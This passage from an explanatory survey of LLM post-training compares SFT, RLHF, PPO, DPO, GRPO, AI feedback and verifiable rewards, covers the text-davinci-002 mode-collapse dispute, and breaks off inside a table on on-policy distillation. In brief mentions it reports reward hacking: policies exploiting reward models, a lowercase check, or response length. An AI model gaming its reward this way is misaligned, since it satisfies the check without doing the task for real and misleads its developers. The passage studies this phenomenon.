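Karpathy had written in the post that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. That became outdated five months later, when DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* explains that R1-Zero learned to reason step by step through large-scale reinforcement learning on a base model, without prior SFT. This was possible in mathematics and code because a program can check the results. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) then described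 training with verifiable rewards as a major new stage, and SFT and RLHF as short stages by comparison.

Karpathy's point about open-ended tasks held up for longer. *The State Of LLMs 2025* reports that developers were still using verifiable rewards mainly for mathematics and code at the end of 2025. His examples had included summarising an article and telling a joke, which have no verifiable reward. He also remained sceptical of reinforcement learning in general. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports that he called its reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, but still thought reinforcement learning was an improvement on imitating human answers.

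### One gradient for imitation and reward

Other researchers have tried to describe SFT and reinforcement learning as versions of the same process. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, start from a single objective, the expected reward minus a charge for moving away from the demonstrators' distribution $q$:

$$J_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\mu\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

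Its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first is the policy gradient, which weights the policy's own responses by their rewards. The second is the SFT gradient, which gives every human demonstration the same weight, $\mu$. Lv and colleagues fit PPO, GRPO and several other methods into the same form by allowing different advantage estimates, different sample weights, and rules such as clipping that switch off some updates. They conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning can share one loss "without intrinsic conflict".

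The three-response example shows that the imitation and reward terms can conflict even when they are part of the same loss. With $\mu=1$, the best policy gives B 29% of the time and C 71%. At that point, the imitation term raises B's logit by 0.21 and lowers C's by 0.21, while the reward term does the reverse. The two gradients cancel, so training stops. The developers' choice of $\mu$ determines where this happens.

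Combining the two objectives also gives a different result from applying them in sequence. With $\beta=1$, SFT followed by penalised reinforcement learning gives B 27% of the time, close to the 29% from joint training. With both coefficients at 0.1, joint training gives B 4.8% of the time, compared with only 0.005% for the sequence. The difference comes from the direction of the divergence, since forward KL heavily penalises giving almost no probability to a response that demonstrators often wrote. GX-Chen and colleagues prove more generally that forward and reverse penalties lead to different families of optimal policies.

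A common formula still helps developers design new methods, because it shows which parts they can exchange. Lv and colleagues built a method that trains on demonstrations for questions the model usually gets wrong and uses reinforcement learning for those it can already answer. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7 points higher than their strongest baseline on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. This is consistent with policy gradients being weak when none of the sampled responses succeeds.

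Methods that share the formula may still have different effects, because it leaves open which responses the model trains on and how much each counts. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models before and after further training, estimating how much each internal connection contributed when the models solved mathematics problems. PPO and GRPO generally strengthened the connections and made their use more varied. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, had weaker and less consistent effects. However, only one pair used DPO, and it came from a different model family, so the model itself may account for some of the difference.

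### Why on-policy training can still help

If the objectives can coincide, it is puzzling that developers fit a reward model and sample from the policy. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, and sampling more text adds no human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, RLHF gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. The conditions are that policies and reward models can express the same set of preferences and that optimisation is exact.

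They then tested this on Reddit summaries by training an offline and an online version with the same starting model, comparisons and algorithm (DPO). The offline version trained on the original comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on those comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online version's summaries, with an advantage of 10 to 12 percentage points across datasets of different sizes.

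Several explanations did not fit the results. Training the offline version for twice as long did not close the gap, so extra gradient steps were not the reason. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for online training hardly improved it, which counts against the idea that additional samples make optimisation easier. A third idea was that reward models gain more than policies do from varied training text. When all the comparisons came from the SFT model, online training that started from that model did only about as well as offline training. But online training still improved a policy already trained offline, which this idea does not predict.

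Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a procedure for writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples. If so, fitting a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple rule. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy selected the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

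The explanation also predicts that online training will lose its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. For two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, the advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary's overlap with a human-written one. A model would need the human-written summary to judge by that standard, and it could then write that summary out.

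These tests make the explanation plausible, but they do not rule out others. For example, two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement. All the experiments used one kind of task. Because both versions used DPO, the results support training on fresh samples scored by a reward model, but they are not evidence for preferring PPO as the algorithm.

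## Telling the effects of the stages apart

Knowing the purpose of each training stage isn't enough to tell which one produced a particular behavior in a finished model. In 2022, many people blamed RLHF for the repetitive responses of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, then learned that OpenAI had trained the model with SFT instead.

### The text-davinci-002 mistake

In January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which developers use its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) called RLHF the "core technique" behind them, and readers assumed this was true of text-davinci-002.

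*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher writing as Janus, described how little text-davinci-002's responses varied. Asked "are bugs real?", the model almost always replied that there was no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When Janus changed a sentence in the middle of a text-davinci-002 response, the text that followed usually fit the change and then returned to nearly the same ending.

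Janus also tried raising the temperature, which evens out the token probabilities before each draw. At 1.4 the responses hardly changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense. The model therefore differed from its predecessor by more than a general increase in confidence.

The post's original title attributed this "mode collapse" to RLHF, which seemed natural because maximising a reward tends to narrow a model's responses. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

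In late 2022, OpenAI released an index of its models that described how it had trained them. It had trained text-davinci-002 by SFT on human demonstrations and on model-written samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME. Text-davinci-003, released on 28 November, was the first in the series trained with PPO against a reward model.

Even this did not fully rule out an effect of RLHF. When someone asked which models had written the top-rated samples, Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team at OpenAI, answered that the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few base models if any. If some of those models had been through RLHF, SFT on their samples may have trained text-davinci-002 to behave like them.

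People still disagree about whether OpenAI misled its readers. In 2025, critics on the forum LessWrong accused it of having lied for ten months, while others replied that careful readers could have avoided the mistake. In a footnote to the January announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the models on the API used "a similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later. It did not disclose there that the difference was the absence of PPO, and in the main text it described the full pipeline and then said that the resulting models were on the API. Janus had discussed the model's supposed RLHF training with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected.

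### Comparing the models' entropy

Researchers at Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the original work, later compared the models in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. After readers pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 had both started from a newer base model, code-davinci-002, they used that one in place of davinci. They measured the entropy of the next token,

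$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If it gives all 101 integers from 0 to 100 equal probability, the entropy is 4.62. If it gives 97 half the probability and divides the rest equally, the entropy is 3.00.

On Janus's first prompt, text-davinci-003 did not show the same preference for 97. Across four prompts that asked for random numbers, the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the other two models, and on a fifth prompt it had the lowest. The researchers suggested that the KL penalty, which ordinary SFT lacks, had preserved variety in the RLHF model.

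One commenter objected that text-davinci-003 was much narrower than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, and that next-token entropy could miss this. A hundred equally likely wordings of one answer have the same entropy as a hundred different answers. The commenter recalled a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, though the events before it varied. The criticism of the measure is sound, but the claim about poetry rests on one person's reading. The researchers had tried to compare whole responses by meaning, but gave up because their software rated similar responses as far apart.

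*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) later confirmed that aligned models are bad at randomness. It reports that when asked for an integer from 0 to 10, base models came much closer to choosing each number equally often than the aligned models built on them. Aligned models did better when writing a whole sequence of numbers, but they rarely repeated a number, which a random process often does. Comparing the base model with the final model shows that later training reduces variety, but not which stage is responsible.

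### Narrow and wide senses of RLHF

The name "RLHF" added to the confusion. A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post observed that some people use it to mean PPO against a reward model, while others include any reinforcement learning in which people supply the reward. The commenter counted FeedME as RLHF in the wider sense, but another objected that supervised training on good samples is not reinforcement learning.

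The three-response example shows why both positions are reasonable. The base model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose labellers give the top rating to no A responses, 10% of B responses and 50% of C responses. A model trained to imitate the top-rated samples gives B 37.5% of the time and C 62.5%. If the developers draw new samples from this model, have them rated and train again, C rises to 89%, and after a third round to 98%. One round imitates a filtered dataset, while repeated rounds approach the policy that maximises the chance of a top rating, much as a policy gradient would.

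More recent terms are broader. Preference fine-tuning covers any training on judgements of which response is better, including DPO. Lambert describes SFT followed by selection with a reward model as the simplest way to get a "preference-tuned" model, a step before full RLHF. Post-training covers everything done to a base model after pretraining, including SFT. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* calls early chat models "post-trained (or RLHF-tuned)", while Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, apply "post-training" to every recipe since InstructGPT. On a page about *mode collapse*, the writer Gwern Branwen attributes lost variety to post-training "like RLHF or instruction-tuning", which avoids the 2022 mistake but doesn't specify which stage caused the loss.

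### Better responses with less variety

To separate the effects of the stages, researchers have to train several models from the same base. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. They trained one model by SFT on summaries of Reddit posts and another by SFT followed by PPO. They also tried best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. This method uses the reward model without changing the policy, so it helps distinguish the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning.

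GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-16 ranked highest, followed by RLHF and then SFT, both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which none of the models had been trained to summarise. All three did worse on news, by similar amounts. RLHF therefore produced better summaries of unfamiliar text than SFT did, but it did not improve how well the skill transferred.

For general instructions, Kirk and colleagues used existing models from AlpacaFarm. RLHF performed better than both other methods. On a moderately different set of instructions, performance again fell by about the same amount for all three methods. On requests with several steps that built on one another, performance fell much less for RLHF than for SFT. However, AlpacaFarm's SFT model had learned from responses written by text-davinci-003, so the supposedly supervised model was imitating one trained with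 RLHF.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT summaries on measures of wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradicted one another, showed no difference. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF. Best-of-16 did not reduce variety across posts on the first two measures, so the reward model alone cannot explain the reduction after RLHF.

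This is much better evidence than the comparison of OpenAI's models, because the researchers knew how each model had been trained. However, it covers only short summaries. The researchers found no meaningful differences in variety among the instruction-following models, but their measures were not suited to those models' longer responses.

Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries worse, as expected, but also less varied. Training evidently does not always match the closed-form optimum. That optimum moves back towards the SFT model as the penalty grows, so the summaries should become more varied whenever the SFT model is the more varied one.

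### Following an unfamiliar rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models learn a rule or only the training answers. In a card game, a model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left".

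Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO. The table shows performance under the unfamiliar rule. The card scores are the percentage of games solved, and the navigation scores are the percentage of correct steps.

| Task | Before | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
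| Cards shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

More SFT made the models worse on every task, and PPO made them better. The title overstates PPO's benefit, since it improved the card scores by only 3 to 3.5 points. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept giving compass directions after the prompt asked for relative ones, which is a failure to follow the prompt rather than a loss of spatial skill. SFT was still useful as preparation, because it stabilised the answer format so that PPO could improve the answers.

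The experiment provides little evidence about human feedback, because a program checked the answers and the model could revise them after reading the program's response. PPO and SFT also differed in both data and objective, since PPO trained on the model's own attempts and SFT used fixed examples.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) addresses this last point. It accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better in models that process images and text, but looks for the reason in the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close the gap. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's outputs than after reinforcement learning. If filtering works, the claim that "SFT memorises" applies more to particular datasets than to supervised training in general.

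### Forgetting earlier skills

Training on a new task can also damage old abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared language models and robot-control models trained with either SFT or reinforcement learning to similar performance on a new task. Those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task.

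Shenfeld and colleagues explain that many policies can solve a task, and that reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends to find one close to the base model. In the three-response example, suppose that B and C are correct and A is wrong. The closest policy that always succeeds keeps B three times as likely as C and has a divergence of 0.92 from the base model. A policy gradient reinforces B more because it samples B more often, but even a policy that always gives B has a divergence of only 1.20. If all the demonstrations happen to be C, SFT reaches the same success rate at a divergence of 2.30.

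By this reasoning, SFT should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning if its demonstrations resemble what the model would have written. Reinforcement learning's advantage would then come from using on-policy data, since it trains on the model's own outputs.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning as alternatives, at equal performance on the new task. Their result does not imply that adding reinforcement learning to a model will leave its other abilities intact. For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied PPO after SFT, so PPO's changes came on top of those SFT had already made. PPO without the pretraining mix scored below the SFT model on several benchmarks, but this need not contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' finding.

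### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

In his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" because imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success.

Christiano replied that comparisons of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 suggested "real but modest effects". He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with its users, made it easy to try, and released it when few people realised how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

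Published comparisons of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, are mixed. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, from a company that supplied human feedback to OpenAI, tested both on 250 restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 classified 87.2% correctly and text-davinci-002 91.6%. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30% more accurate. It was also much better at rhyming, but its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so these differences may not be due to PPO.

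The kind of imitation Christiano's claim refers to also matters. InstructGPT's labellers had clearly preferred the full pipeline to SFT on demonstrations. But text-davinci-002 had also learned from top-rated samples, so it had already benefited from human judgements of model outputs.

Habryka's main objection was that RLHF gives developers finer control, especially over what a chatbot should not say. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, whose hostile replies made news in February 2023. He called it "economically unviable", relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. One reply was that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good responses only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. That would reconcile much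 of the evidence, since average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of how a chatbot behaves when users try to provoke it. Sydney is weak evidence for either side, because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, and because it read web pages that users could plant.

A better test would train three models from the same base, using the same conversations and the same number of hours of human work. One would imitate demonstrations, another top-rated samples, and the third would go through SFT and then PPO against a reward model. Testers would then compare the models' typical responses, and their worst responses when deliberately provoked. If the model trained on top-rated samples matched the PPO model on both, Christiano would be right about the training. If it matched only on typical responses, Habryka's point about control would still hold.

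Even that test would not explain ChatGPT's popularity, which also depended on the free chat page. To measure how much RLHF contributed, a company would have to assign users at random to the different models, behind the same page, and count how many came back. Outside researchers could not have run either test on OpenAI's models, and in 2023 OpenAI began withdrawing access to code-davinci-002, the base model that such a comparison would need.

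## Replacing the parts, from best-of-n sampling to the recipes of 2026

Outside researchers could not examine OpenAI's models stage by stage, but they could build their own pipelines with a part missing. Since 2021, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have found working substitutes for the policy gradient, the reward model, the value network, the human comparisons and even the initial SFT. Most of these experiments left the other parts in place, so they give some idea of what the replaced part contributed. By 2026, the published recipes for large models combined several substitutes.

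### Choosing among samples

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model when answering a prompt instead of during training. It samples n responses and shows the user only the one with the highest score. It needs no policy gradient, value network or KL penalty, but it still needs the reward model and the comparisons used to train it. In the three-response example, the best of four samples from the base model is A 13% of the time, B 53% and C 34%. With 64 samples, it is C 99.9% of the time.

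In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared best-of-n sampling directly with PPO. They used about 6,000 demonstrations to train GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser, and about 16,000 comparisons to train the reward model. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the model trained on demonstrations to a single answer from it 68% of the time. When that model was trained further with PPO, people preferred its answers to the same baseline only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

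Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites and evaluate afterwards which were useful. The reward model was trained mostly on outputs from imitation-trained models and best-of-n sampling, so PPO may have been able to exploit it more easily. PPO also makes a policy's answers less varied, so best-of-n sampling has less to choose from. Tuning the imitation-trained model more carefully had already removed much of PPO's apparent advantage over it, which shows that a badly tuned baseline can make reinforcement learning look better than it is.

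The later experiments by Kirk and colleagues, in which best-of-16 summaries ranked above those of a PPO policy, also suggest that a good reward model can provide much of the benefit of RLHF without any change to the policy. However, the developer then has to generate 16 or 64 responses every time someone asks a question.

Fine-tuning the model on the selected responses moves the extra computation from inference to training. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023 and called it rejection sampling. The model wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the selected responses with the ordinary SFT loss. Meta used only this method in the early rounds and added PPO at the end. For Llama 3, in 2024, it dropped PPO and followed rejection sampling with direct preference optimization.

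As with imitating top-rated samples, repeated rounds approach what a policy gradient would do, but each round trains only on the winning responses, whereas a policy gradient also lowers the probability of the losing ones.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the comparisons and the KL penalty but removed both the separate reward model and the sampling. They started from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Earlier work had used it to find the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

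$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. The loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is then

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\!\big(1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))}\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

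This is the usual reward model loss, with the policy's own log ratio in place of the reward. The three-response example confirms that the log ratios contain the rewards. The table uses the optimal policy for $\beta=1$, for which $\log Z$ is 0.77.

| Response | Reference model | Optimal policy | Log ratio | Log ratio plus $\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.77 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.23 | 1 |
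| C | 0.10 | 0.34 | +1.23 | 2 |

The log ratios of B and A differ by 1, the original gap between their rewards. Training a policy to minimise the loss on enough comparisons of these responses would produce the same probabilities without computing a reward.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every log ratio is zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. A gradient step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. As with a reward model, the step is largest for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. Training needs two networks, the policy and the reference model, whereas PPO needs four.

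The loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios, so it can fall without the chosen response becoming common. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.5. If training moves these to 0.05 and 0.4, the loss with $\beta=1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.15, although the policy still gives the rejected response eight times as often.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace this to a hidden assumption. They prove that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the optimal RLHF policy prefers the responses people preferred, and they propose adding constraints to enforce this. The assumption fails even in the three-response example when $\beta=2$, where the optimal policy gives A 44% of the time and B 36%, although labellers prefer B. The strength of the penalty causes this failure, and PPO would approach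 the same policy if it ran long enough.

### How DPO compares with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Later comparisons are less favorable to DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which carefully tuned PPO did better. It also cites one by Ivison and colleagues in which switching from DPO to PPO improved results by 2.5%, while better preference data improved them by 8%.

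For *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI compared PPO and DPO on the same prompts and preference data. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and it used about 14 times as much computing, taking about 28 hours on two machines compared with DPO's 4 hours on one. The researchers trained PPO's reward model only once and did not tune it, so PPO might have come out ahead with more work. They chose DPO because it let them run many more experiments on the data.

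Settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm in an earlier round of tests for the same project. The starting model averaged 55.7. Two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5, and ordinary DPO scored 55.2. A version of DPO that divides each log-probability by the response's length scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. SimPO, which also drops the reference model, scored 51.8 and 52.9. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* nevertheless recommends SimPO as the best default for most developers, so a ranking from one project may not hold in another.

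DPO trains on fixed data, which brings back a problem that sampling had solved. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that wrong labels can distort a DPO policy and that the method can exploit response length. The Tülu 3 researchers got better results when some of the compared responses came from the model they were about to train. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that DPO on fresh samples beat DPO on old ones. Removing the reinforcement learning algorithm seems to hurt results only a little, and less than removing the on-policy data does.

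### Dropping the value network

Other researchers kept the policy gradient but removed the value network, which in PPO predicts the final score from unfinished text. In 2024 Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at the company Cohere argued that language models did not need most of PPO's components. Researchers had developed these for policies that start out acting at random and produce very noisy gradients, whereas a language model has already been through pretraining and SFT. Ahmadian's group returned to REINFORCE, treated the whole response as one action, and sampled several responses per prompt, using the average reward of the others as the baseline for each response. This simpler method did better than PPO in their tests.

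DeepSeek's GRPO, also from 2024, uses the same idea but then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, Ahmadian's baseline gives each correct one an advantage of +0.86 and each incorrect one −0.29, while GRPO gives them +1.73 and −0.58. The ratio is the same, but dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which nearly all the responses get the same reward. The standard deviation is 0.33 if one response in eight is correct and 0.5 if half are, so the same difference in reward counts about 1.5 times as much in the first case.

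GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and originally kept the KL penalty too. It avoids holding a large network in memory but needs more samples. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes training with groups of 32 responses and without the KL penalty, which the developers removed to speed up improvement. They trained mainly on questions that their previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve.

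Dropping the value network also removed a less obvious need for a reward model. The Tülu 3 researchers used PPO to train on answers that a program could check. The program supplied the reward, but they got the best results when they started the value network as a copy of a reward model. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the institute's next large model no longer needed a reward model for this stage because the developers had switched to GRPO.

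### Judgements from other models

With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons instead of people. For Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, people wrote a page or so of principles instead of making tens of thousands of choices between responses to train for harmlessness. The model first criticised and rewrote its own responses according to the principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. A model then saw pairs of responses and chose the one that better followed a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as usual.

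To build Tülu 3's preference data, developers had four models each write a response to every prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a program picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 334,000 of these pairs, while InstructGPT's labellers had ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts.

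The choice of judge hardly mattered, as models trained on the judgements of five different language models had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. The researchers also took prompts from existing preference datasets, including the human-labelled HelpSteer2, and generated new responses and judgements. The new datasets produced better models than the originals. This does not show that GPT-4o judges better than people, since the responses had changed too.

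AI feedback is cheap enough to collect again as the policy changes, which was difficult with human labellers. But much of the AI judge's training in what makes a good answer came from earlier human feedback, and the new model will learn the judge's biases, including any preference for long or confident answers. If all developers use a few similar judges, their models are likely to have the same faults.

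### Answers that a program can check

Verifiable rewards remove the comparisons and the reward model together. The *Tulu 3* paper gave the approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its objective is the penalised reward of RLHF with a simple check in place of the learned score:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

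About 15,000 of the prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and another 15,000 contained instructions that a program could check, such as a limit on length. Training started from the DPO model and used PPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on grade-school mathematics and from 42.0 to 43.7 on harder mathematics, but its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. When the researchers added a reward model's score to the check, the results became noisier and generally worse.

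Over-optimisation can occur even when the check is correct. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually fell. The check measures only part of what makes a response good. For example, a program that tests only whether a response is entirely in lowercase will give a nonsensical response full marks if it is in lowercase.

The gains in *Tulu 3* were modest, but two months later DeepSeek's R1 showed how much the approach could do at scale. The RLHF Book puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the model's total computing, most of which went to pretraining. By November 2025, reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, a much smaller model, was running for four weeks on 200 GPUs, or about 134,000 GPU hours.

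### Starting without SFT

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek removed the initial SFT as well. It used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. Training could work without SFT because pretraining had by then made base models good enough at mathematics and code that some samples were correct from the start.

R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its reasoning mixed languages and was difficult to read, since nothing in its training rewarded readability. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable examples of reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to write several hundred thousand more examples, kept the good ones, and repeated SFT on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary requests. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checks for mathematics and code with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.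 R1, the model that people used, therefore relied on SFT, reward models and preference data, which R1-Zero had shown were not needed for solving problems.

The Tülu 3 experiments suggest another reason to prepare the model. During reinforcement learning, a weaker SFT model reached the same reward on the training problems as the DPO model, but it moved further from its starting point and usually scored lower on new problems.

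### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a recipe that keeps InstructGPT's three-stage outline but changes each stage. The model goes through SFT on model-written reasoning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using an extension of GRPO. The Allen Institute for AI published the scores its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model reached after each stage. It then extended the last stage from 750 steps to 2,300, which produced Olmo 3.1.

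| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved conversation the most, as expected from training on preferences, but it also helped with mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning improved performance more when it followed DPO than when it followed SFT directly. It doubled the score on precise instructions but gradually erased all of DPO's gain in chat. The AlpacaEval score fell by 9.5 points, more than noise would explain, since repeated evaluations of the same model typically differ by about 1.2. Training on checkable tasks had damaged performance on a test of preference,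 roughly the reverse of the alignment tax of 2022, when training on preferences damaged performance on benchmarks.

### Several specialists, one final model

Other developers responded to such conflicts by training separate models and combining them afterwards. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Xiaomi began with SFT on millions of responses written by its own specialised models, then used reinforcement learning to train a set of specialists, including ones for search, coding, mathematics and safety. Programs and a language-model judge checked responses to tasks with definite answers. For helpfulness and safety, the judge compared each response with a rubric (a written list of criteria) and with reference answers.

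*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows a similar plan. More than ten specialists each go through SFT and then GRPO in their own fields. On-policy distillation then trains one model, the student, to imitate these specialists, its teachers. This step entirely replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage in which DeepSeek's previous model trained on all the tasks together.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes the responses and the student learns them by SFT, with the usual mismatch between the text it trains on and the text it later produces. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response. The teacher appropriate to the task then reads it and computes the probability it would have given each token in that position. In one common version, the advantage of token $k$ is

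$$\hat A_k=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

The table shows three tokens from an invented response.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
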